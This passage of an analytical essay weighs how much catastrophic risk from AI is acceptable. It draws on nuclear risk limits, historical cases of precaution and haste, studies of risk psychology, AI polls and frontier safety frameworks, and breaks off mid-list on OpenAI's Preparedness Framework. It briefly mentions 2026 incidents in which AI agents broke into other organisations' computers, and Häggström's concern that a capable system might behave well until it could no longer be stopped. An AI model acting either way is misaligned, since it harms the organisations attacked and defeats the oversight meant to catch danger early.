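Nuclear regulators do not rely on the calculation alone when knowledge is poor. ONR says inspectors may focus on the size of the hazard when the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, and it expects operators to offset uncertainty with cautious assumptions. For accidents that could cause a large release of radioactive material, operators should show that the accident is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. An AI developer trying to meet the same standard would struggle to justify that confidence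 without a record of failures or a good theory of how its systems work.

The British framework also sets an unacceptable level of risk, above which ALARP does not apply, and this limit carries over more easily. A risk of extinction is a risk of death for every person, so under the limit for individual members of the public it would be unacceptable above 0.01% a year. The limit for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people is stricter, at 0.001% a year. The AI Futures Project used 1% a month as an example for one company, which comes to about 11% a year, more than 10,000 times the nuclear limit.

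The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Futures Project was describing an emergency in which the danger without regulation was far greater, whereas a country can usually do without one more reactor. A developer might therefore ask to be treated like an old nuclear plant that cannot yet meet the limit. It would have to show that it had no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk, but waiting is often a practicable way to do so.

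## What past cases of caution and haste show

People who argue for caution cite asbestos, which went on killing workers for decades after the first warnings, while people who argue for haste cite drugs that reached patients too late. Researchers have tried to count both kinds of mistake, which they call false negatives (real dangers that people failed to act on) and false positives (precautions against dangers that turned out not to exist).

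### A century of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes about false negatives. The first, from 2001, examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm from a selection of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, and drew twelve lessons.

Asbestos is one of the cases in the 2001 volume. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned about the dust in 1898, and in 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but only for parts of the industry. The epidemiologist Richard Doll linked heavy exposure to lung cancer in 1955. By 1960, doctors in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, including in people who had lived near the mines but never worked in them. Britain did not ban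 the last type of asbestos until 1999.

Mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person breathes in asbestos fibres, so the harm was largely invisible while it was building up, and a ban could not help people already exposed. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The 2001 volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of some 52,600 expected victims.

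That estimate assumes that everyone would have obeyed a ban, and it leaves out the fires that asbestos prevented and any harm from its substitutes. These omissions seem unlikely to outweigh 34,000 victims. The bigger problem is that the European Environment Agency's team chose asbestos because it had turned out badly, so the case shows that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

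### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a later, more thorough search. It examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms, mostly from a few books critical of regulation, and confirmed that four were.

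A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Judgments of the evidence relied on international expert panels where possible, then on national agencies, then on the scientific literature.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, list all the cases, which divide as follows.

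| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the alleged danger | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the American authorities' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a government decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did far less damage than expected.

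Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls the count an excellent idea but objects that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The share of false positives does depend on how one treats the 32 disputed cases. The four false positives are about 5% of all 88 cases, but 12.5% of the 32 that Hansen and colleagues considered settled either way. If all the disputed dangers turned out to be imaginary, and regulators had acted on each of them, the share of all 88 would be 41%.

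It is also awkward to exclude the six cases in which a precaution would create another risk, because Sunstein warns about that kind of harm. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism. American officials required less nitrite in bacon and an additive that blocks the carcinogens, rather than banning nitrites. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the carcinogens. This sensible compromise supports graded caution better than it supports either side's general view of regulation.

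Hansen and Tickner's study can't establish their conclusion that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, because it measures how many of the critics' complaints hold up, not how many precautions were needless. They also mention that regulators may already focus on avoiding false positives, which would make these errors rare. If so, a stricter precautionary rule could produce many more of them.

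### A false alarm that may have been a good bet

The swine flu case shows why a precaution can be reasonable at the time even if it proves needless. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918–19 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would "gamble on the side of caution".

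The pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

Hansen and Tickner say that even in hindsight, the 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu was not obviously wrong. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the financial loss from a similar pandemic, the $135 million program was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4%. This calculation leaves out both the vaccine's side effects and the lives it would have saved.

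President Ford might have done better in 1976 to have the swine flu vaccine made and stored until the flu reappeared. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested this, but the committee never properly discussed it. A few members reportedly rejected the idea during a break because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 flu pandemic only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks. Putting off a decision until more is known helps only if there will still be time to act.

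### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because the replacement electricity was more expensive.

The researchers compared 21 large Japanese cities between 2007 and 2014. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and the government approved the rises at different times in different places. These differences helped separate the effect of prices from that of other changes after the disaster. When electricity became 10% more expensive, households used about 3% less of it. Most Japanese homes are heated by electric air conditioners, so using less electricity left people colder in winter. An hour below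 freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.03%, and a 10% price rise added another 0.01%. The researchers found no such effect in milder weather, which makes it more convincing that reduced heating caused the additional deaths.

One study estimates that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima nuclear accident caused 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in cities with 28% of Japan's population. The national figure would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere responded in the same way. Other researchers have projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation, and the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232.

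The main weakness is that Neidell and colleagues attribute the whole price rise to the shutdown. Prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, compared with 29% to 38% in three of the regions that had depended on it. If prices everywhere would have risen by 14% anyway, between a third and a half of the deaths in those regions were not due to the shutdown. The national death toll from the shutdown would then be roughly 2,250 to 3,000, still more than the accident's estimated toll of 1,362.

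But the shutdown came too late to prevent the accident, so it should be judged by the future accidents it could prevent, not by that toll. At 4,500 deaths in four years, closing the reactors saved lives on balance only if Japan would otherwise have had another Fukushima about every 15 months. Even at half that number of deaths, it would have needed one every two and a half years. A worse accident was possible, and deaths aren't the only harm from a meltdown, which can leave a large area uninhabitable. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from burning more fossil fuel. The estimate is good evidence that a precaution can kill more people than it saves, as Sunstein argued.

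### Faster approval of drugs

In 1992, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees in return for deadlines on its reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and market withdrawals to estimate whether the extra speed was worth the extra danger. They put the benefit at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and the loss from unsafe drugs at 56,000 years at most. For that upper limit, they deliberately made the harsh assumptions that the faster reviews caused every safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

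Philipson and colleagues did this by estimating an economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion and converting it into years of life, rather than by counting people who lived longer. Their figures imply that they valued a year of life at $100,000 and converted the whole gain, including $7 billion to $11 billion for the drug companies. At that rate, the patients' share alone, $7 billion to $20 billion, would be worth 70,000 to 200,000 years. That still exceeds the 56,000 years counted as harm, though only narrowly at the lower end. The 56,000 also excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

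Drugs still had to be tested before the faster reviews, so the study supports deciding faster on existing evidence, but not deciding with less evidence.

*Life years lost due to regulatory and reimbursement delays*, a study of recent drugs for prostate, breast and lung cancer, gives preliminary figures for Europe. In England, an average of 774 days passed between evidence that a drug worked and a decision on public funding, and patients lost about 46,500 years of life because of the delays. Nearly half of that loss came after regulators had approved the drugs, while another body was assessing them for the health service, so not all of it can be blamed on caution about safety. The study also includes only drugs that the health services eventually accepted, so it leaves out what patients gained by being spared bad ones.

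### Whether the atmosphere could burn

These studies cover harms that kill some people but leave survivors who can count the deaths. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb had to consider whether it might kill everyone. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion could be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was almost certainly impossible, and others kept checking before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

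Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated 1946, a year after the test. A fire in the air could sustain itself only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate higher than they thought realistic. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach. The three physicists nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

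The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, had told her he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit would have allowed some 6,900 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe rejected the story that anyone had calculated such a probability, and said a runaway reaction in the atmosphere was impossible. People often cite the project as an early example of a risk ceiling, but Bethe's account makes it doubtful that the project ever had one.

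A calculation that a disaster is nearly impossible may itself contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the total risk is

P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion if it is sound, but it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. An independent check of the argument might therefore help, but a more precise calculation would hardly make a difference.

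In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected its test in the Pacific to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The Trinity physicists were right to proceed only if they had also correctly judged the risk of not proceeding. Many had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, but the danger that had originally justified the hurry had passed. The leaders also did not ask the public, who knew nothing about the project, to accept even a tiny chance of extinction.

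AI developers are less able to make such a calculation. The physicists knew which reaction they were worried about and could set a limit on the energy it would release. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave, so a developer can't put a limit on the danger by assuming the worst plausible value of one or two quantities. Trinity is a good precedent for checking before an irreversible step, but it gives developers little reason to expect that the check will be reassuring.

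### Asilomar and the rules that loosened

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg postponed a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, after colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. In July 1974, he and other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments of this kind.

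About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued rules in 1976. These set four levels of laboratory containment and required some researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

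Scientists then tested the danger under containment. In one set of experiments, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were much less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment. This is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, since NIH relaxed the rules as reassuring evidence arrived.

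The rules did hinder some research. In 1978, a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where it found that it had copied rat insulin by mistake. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically, and announced the same year that it had made human insulin in bacteria. The drug went on sale in 1982, so the precautions can't have delayed it for very long.

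The benefits of the precautions are harder to judge. No known epidemic came from the research, even after the rules were relaxed, which suggests that most of the early experiments were never very dangerous. Asilomar might even count as a false alarm under Hansen and colleagues' definition. It is better evidence that precautions can be temporary and impose little burden than that they prevented a disaster.

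Several conditions that let scientists pause recombinant DNA research with little sacrifice are missing in AI. The pause affected a small research community that depended heavily on public money and had no products to sell yet. Even then, in 1977 a San Francisco team competing to copy the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it. AI companies have far more money at stake and stronger rivals. Researchers can also study bacteria in a sealed room, whereas an AI system has to exchange information with people or computers to be useful.

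### What history leaves out

Studies of past caution underestimate the losses it caused, and the error is largest for technologies that nobody ever developed. When a drug arrives two years late, economists can use its sales to estimate what was lost during the delay, but they have no sales to study if its maker abandoned the drug because the trials were too expensive. For AI, this problem matters much more when judging a permanent ban than a one-year pause, because people could estimate the losses from a pause once the delayed systems were in use.

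Disasters that a precaution prevents are usually invisible too. Americans know what they gained when a regulator held back thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, because other countries sold the drug and thousands of children there were born with severe limb defects. If one country's AI system could endanger the whole world, there would be no unaffected country to compare against.

The choice of cases also distorts our view of history. Suppose that regulators receive 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are about real dangers, and act on half of each kind. They will miss 50 real dangers and take 450 needless precautions. A researcher who starts from disasters will find only the 50 missed dangers, while a critic who collects needless rules will find only the 450 precautions. To learn the true proportions, someone would have to list warnings as they are made and track what happens after each one.

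This almost completely undermines attempts to estimate from famous cases how likely warnings about AI are to be correct. It weakens what the cases show about causes much less. Asbestos killed so many people partly because the harm appeared decades after exposure, and that remains true however many other warnings were mistaken. A danger from AI that stayed hidden until companies depended on the technology would be hard to correct for the same reason.

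Extinction is the hardest risk to judge from past cases, because no society that suffers it can record it. Even if we ignore that problem, our survival so far is limited evidence of safety. If each of the hundred or so major inventions that Scott Alexander counted had carried an independent 3% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an average risk above 3% is unlikely. But our survival is quite compatible with a 0.5% risk each time, which would be intolerable in a nuclear power station, because the chance of surviving all hundred would then be about 61%.

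Most past inventions could not plausibly have killed everyone, so surviving them gives us little evidence about AI that is more capable than people. Some philosophers think survival would tell us little even if those inventions had been that dangerous, since no one could have observed human extinction. John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that this goes too far. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

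This limit doesn't apply to harm that leaves survivors, and smaller failures can give warning of larger ones. Castle Bravo showed that weapons designers could be badly wrong, and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers gave AI developers similar evidence. But people can learn from small failures only if they happen before the large ones. Häggström fears that a capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, in which case its developers would see a long record without accidents beforehand.

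## What experiments and surveys show about attitudes to risk

Past cases leave a lot of room for judgement about a new danger, so people's attitudes to risk strongly affect what they will allow. Psychologists have found that many people prefer eliminating a small risk to making a larger reduction in a big one, which is called zero-risk bias. This may partly explain the appeal of rules like the Delaney Clause, which banned carcinogenic food additives however small the danger.

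### Two leaking landfills

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for this bias among people with an interest in American environmental policy. They mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on hazardous waste, and about 430 replied. One question described two leaking landfills, one causing 8 cases of cancer a year in a city of two million people and the other causing 4 a year in a city of one million. Respondents had to rank three plans for using limited funds.

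| Plan | Yearly cases left in the larger city | Yearly cases left in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean up both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean up the smaller city's landfill | 6 or 7 | 0 | 6 or 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's landfill | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Half the respondents saw a version in which the complete cleanup left 6 cases in the larger city, so all three plans prevented the same number of cases. Of these respondents, 18% ranked the complete cleanup best. Baron and colleagues count that as zero-risk bias, but it is weak evidence, because people ranking three equally good plans at random would put each one first a third of the time.

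The other half saw a version in which the complete cleanup left 7 cases, one more than the other plans. Still, 42% did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first. Fairness doesn't explain this, because the complete cleanup makes the two cities less equal. Both start with four cases per million people. The complete cleanup leaves none in one city and 3.5 per million in the other, whereas partly cleaning up both landfills leaves two per million in each.

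Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least. Only 9% of the legislators replied, so those who did may not be representative. Baron and colleagues also warn that a postal questionnaire can't reveal people's reasons. For example, some may have assumed that a clean site would need no further monitoring, although the question didn't mention this.

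Another question described waste that was far from any homes and could never reach anyone's drinking water. Overall, 17% of respondents said the company responsible should clean it up regardless of the cost, as did 40% of the environmentalists but only 3% of the waste experts. Those who said yes may have been thinking of wildlife, because the question ruled out harm to people but not to animals.

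About half the respondents (51%) would also rather make a company clean up its own harmless waste than have it spend the same money on a dangerous site left by a bankrupt firm. Many people evidently care about who caused a danger as well as how much harm it does. But over 90% thought removing a carcinogen from drinking water was equally important whether it came from industry or nature. This is some evidence against Sunstein's claim that people think nature is benign, although the comparison was so explicit that respondents could easily see the two cases were alike.

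### Paying for the last few injuries

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, measured the same preference in money. Interviewers at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, showed over 1,500 people a made-up brand of insecticide or toilet cleaner. They said the product caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning and poisoning from inhaling the insecticide, and that each kind occurred 15 times for every 10,000 bottles. They then asked how much more people would pay per bottle for safer versions.

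The table gives the average extra amount for each successive reduction of five injuries of both kinds. The insecticide normally cost $10 and the toilet cleaner $2.

| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
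| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

The amounts fall from the first step to the second, but people would then pay between four and eleven times as much to prevent the last five injuries as to prevent the five before. Economists would expect the amounts to fall with each step, because people have less money left after paying for the earlier ones. Most respondents in each of the four groups valued the last step more than the middle one, so the averages don't just reflect a few very high answers.

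The interviewers also asked what discount people would want on a product that caused one *more* injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles. Depending on the group, 62% to 77% said they wouldn't use it even if someone paid them. Parents who named a figure for the insecticide wanted an average of $3.19 to accept the extra danger, almost nine times what parents would pay for each injury avoided in going from 15 to 10.

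The purchases were hypothetical, and shoppers may reasonably distrust a company that offers them money to use a more dangerous product. Viscusi and colleagues say they designed the study to test theories rather than to measure how much people in general would pay. But if people do react this strongly to small increases in risk, they may reject a new technology that adds a small risk while tolerating a larger, familiar one, even if the technology would reduce the total risk.

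### The certainty effect

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a more general pattern, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. They called it the certainty effect. In one experiment, they asked 95 people to make two hypothetical choices between sums in Israeli pounds.

| | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
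| | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| Second choice | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |
| | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |

The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Let u(x) be the value that a person gives to winning x, and let winning nothing be worth 0. If she goes by expected value, choosing the certain 3,000 means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Dividing both sides by four gives

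0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000),

so she should also choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second pair. Most people did the opposite. No way of valuing money can make both majority choices consistent with expected value. The difference must come from how people treat the probabilities.

Kahneman and Tversky explain this with prospect theory, in which people replace each probability with a decision weight. The weight is larger than the probability when the probability is small, but an impossible event gets a weight of zero. If a shopper reacts to 5 injuries per 10,000 bottles as if there were 15, eliminating them will seem three times as valuable as it should. Viscusi and colleagues give this as one possible reason for their result. Another is that people overestimate small risks but judge a risk of zero correctly.

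Kahneman and Tversky also discuss an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a player has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver and can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both cut the chance of death by one in six. A player who can benefit from her money only if she survives should do the reverse, because with four bullets in the gun she will probably die, so her money is worth less to her. By expected value, she should be willing to give up as much as a third of the benefit she gets from her wealth to go from four bullets to three, but at most a sixth to go from one to none.

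### When certainty is worth paying for

Paying extra for certainty can be reasonable. Viscusi and colleagues point out that a completely safe product also spares people the worry and trouble of thinking about the risk. A parent, for example, can stop keeping watch over the insecticide only when it poses no danger at all.

This defence can even apply to the landfills. In the version where the complete cleanup prevents one fewer case a year, it also frees a million people from worrying about their water. If preventing a case of cancer is worth $5 million, the complete cleanup is the better plan as long as each of them values the relief at more than $5 a year. But several thousand people in an American city of that size will get cancer every year for other reasons. The relief from removing four cases depends on thinking about the landfill in isolation, and choosing the complete cleanup for the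 sake of that relief means that somebody in the other city gets cancer.

The defence is even weaker for a transformative technology, because neither using it nor banning it would remove all danger. A ban might make people feel safe, but that feeling would be mistaken if the baseline risk is high.

### Reluctance to vaccinate

People may also judge a danger more harshly when their own action would cause it. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 American students about a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who may not be the ones the disease would have killed. The students had to give the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should make vaccination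 compulsory.

Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000 children. Just 9% of the students gave a limit that high, while 57% gave one from 1 to 8 and 23% would accept no deaths. A government with a limit of 5 would reject a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and in a population of a million children, 400 more would die as a result.

The students had a table showing the net reduction in deaths, so they were not just overlooking the benefit. When Ritov and Baron changed the story so that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the maximum risk. Many students apparently objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived, even if more children survived overall.

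Some students also objected to the government forcing parents to vaccinate. But that can't be the main explanation, because students in a second experiment were about as reluctant when they imagined deciding for their own child. On average, they would accept about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 from side effects, but about 7.1 if the deaths came from the vaccine failing to prevent the disease. They cared less about the child's chance of dying after vaccination than about whether the vaccine would be the cause.

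Ritov and Baron then told the students that only 100 out of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, but that nobody could test which ones. The overall risk was the same as before, yet this missing information lowered the average limit for a student's own child from about 5.5 to 4.4. Telling them about a similar group who were susceptible to the disease had no clear effect on their willingness to vaccinate. If people think about technology in the same way, they will treat unanswered questions about a release as a reason to wait, and give less thought to unanswered questions about waiting.

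### Whether the effect holds up

These samples were small, and the size of the effect depends on how the question is asked. Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which 80% set a limit below 9 deaths. Someone who chose 8 may only have wanted a small margin for error, so grouping that answer with a refusal to accept any deaths would be misleading.

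Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, doubt that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate. When they asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose between balanced risks from a disease and its vaccine, a clear majority of each group chose the vaccine. In further experiments, they found problems with the earlier measures that could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when they didn't. People's choices depended more on how much they expected to regret a bad outcome, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few respondents mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choices.

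Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, responded with a review and new data. They discuss evidence that some people have the opposite bias, towards action, and a suggestion that what looks like omission bias is sometimes a preference for whatever is normal. This matters for policy because a preference for what is normal would favour holding back when few people use a technology, but carrying on once everybody uses it.

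The evidence about moral judgements is firmer than the evidence about vaccination. In a related 1991 study, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron found that many people judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful failure to act. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated psychology experiments, lists a successful 2020 replication with 313 participants, who judged harm to be more immoral when an action caused it. But condemning someone else's action is different from refusing a vaccine. In *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi tested whether the bias affects how people perceive and remember information about vaccines, and found no sign that it does.

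The safest conclusion is that people often blame others more for causing harm than for allowing it, and that some apply the same distinction to their own choices, though how many is still uncertain.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Calling the preference a bias assumes that causing a death is no worse than letting one happen, which many philosophers deny. Ritov and Baron argue that the distinction is irrelevant when the person choosing knows the consequences of both options. They imagine a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, with the victims picked at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if nobody acts, so everyone has reason to want the action, and someone who refuses to act goes against the wishes of the people he thinks he is protecting.

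They reply similarly to the defence that a parent would feel worse about a death she had caused. The parent feels the regret, but the child dies, so accepting a higher risk of death to avoid that regret would be selfish. This argument is convincing when the difference in risk is large. If the risks are nearly equal, however, a parent could reasonably choose the option that spares her lifelong guilt, because her child would lose almost nothing.

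The argument about the ten and the five works because everybody faces the same odds. It doesn't apply to Hansson's gas leak, where sending in the repairman reduces expected deaths but puts nearly all the danger on him. A new technology could easily be more like the gas leak than the vaccine. In Bostrom's models, for instance, someone with ten years left gains from an early launch of superintelligence at the expense of someone with sixty. The younger person has no reason to want that launch, so her objection need not reflect bias. The vaccination experiments are therefore weak evidence that people are biased when they refuse to let a developer put them in danger.

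Evidence of bias doesn't establish which policy is right. Clarke objected to Sunstein that biases can distort cost-benefit analysis as well as precaution. A person may favour a ban partly because she overvalues certainty, but the ban may still be the best policy if the danger is great enough.

### Polls about AI

Recent polls show strong support for slower or more tightly controlled AI development. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

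The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and that 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

These results are less alike than they look. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so people worried only about their privacy could have chosen the first option. Gallup also didn't tell respondents how much slower development would be. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety and people who would never accept it, and these groups would take opposite sides once someone proved it safe.

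A British poll shows how much support for caution can depend on the wording of the question. In January 2025, YouGov questioned 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI. Eighty-seven percent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. A campaigner could cite either figure as public support for caution, but at least 27% of respondents wanted proof of safety without supporting the ban.

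"Proven safe" is also an easy condition to agree to, because it sounds like zero risk and the question doesn't mention what people would have to give up to get the proof. How strict the condition is depends on what counts as proof, as with the strong precautionary principle. The 17% who would clean up harmless waste regardless of the cost were answering a similar question, but they could have chosen "only if the cost is reasonable".

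All three polls were also taken before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, so they don't measure how those incidents affected opinion.

### Asking for a number

None of these questions measured how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept, and support for going slower doesn't reveal it. In the example of the five-year wait, with a baseline risk of 0.05% a year, someone who would accept a 1% danger and someone who would accept only 0.1% should both wait, because waiting is safer, but the second person would want more safety work before the launch.

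Asking people directly for the highest risk they would accept has problems too. If people are asked what chance of human extinction from AI is acceptable, without any mention of the danger from doing without AI, zero is the obvious answer. If they are also told that delay would leave people exposed to other threats, some will give a higher number. If the survey allows only whole percentages, the lowest answer above zero is 1%, a hundred times the yearly risk of death that British regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public. A person who wanted to apply the regulators' limit to AI would have to answer zero, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that she demanded absolute safety.

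Experts are sensitive to wording too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5% when they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% when they asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

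Those figures are estimates of the danger, not limits on how much of it to accept. In the same survey, about a third of the researchers thought slower progress would be better for humanity's future, while nearly two-fifths preferred faster progress and the rest preferred the current speed. The researchers were much more divided than the American public in the Gallup poll, but they were answering a different question. They were asked, about eighteen months earlier, which speed would make them most optimistic, and the question didn't mention giving up safety rules.

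A better survey would describe the dangers of proceeding and of waiting in the same units and ask people to choose between them. It would also vary the wording at random to see how much the answers changed. Some people might still insist on zero risk, since nearly a quarter of Ritov and Baron's students would accept no deaths from the vaccine even after seeing how many lives it would save. If people kept to their answers after hearing the objections, the results would be useful evidence of what they would consent to. But the results couldn't show what level of risk is right, because a majority might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe without being entitled to impose it on everyone else.

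## How AI developers and governments have drawn the line

Nobody knows how much risk from AI the public would accept, and hardly any laws set a numerical limit, so the companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves how much is acceptable. Many publish their rules in a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025.

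### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests for these capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research.

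Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe who makes the decisions. Together, the two documents give roughly this procedure:

1. Staff test the model and try to draw out everything it can do.
2. They report the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group.
3. If the model has reached High, OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development.
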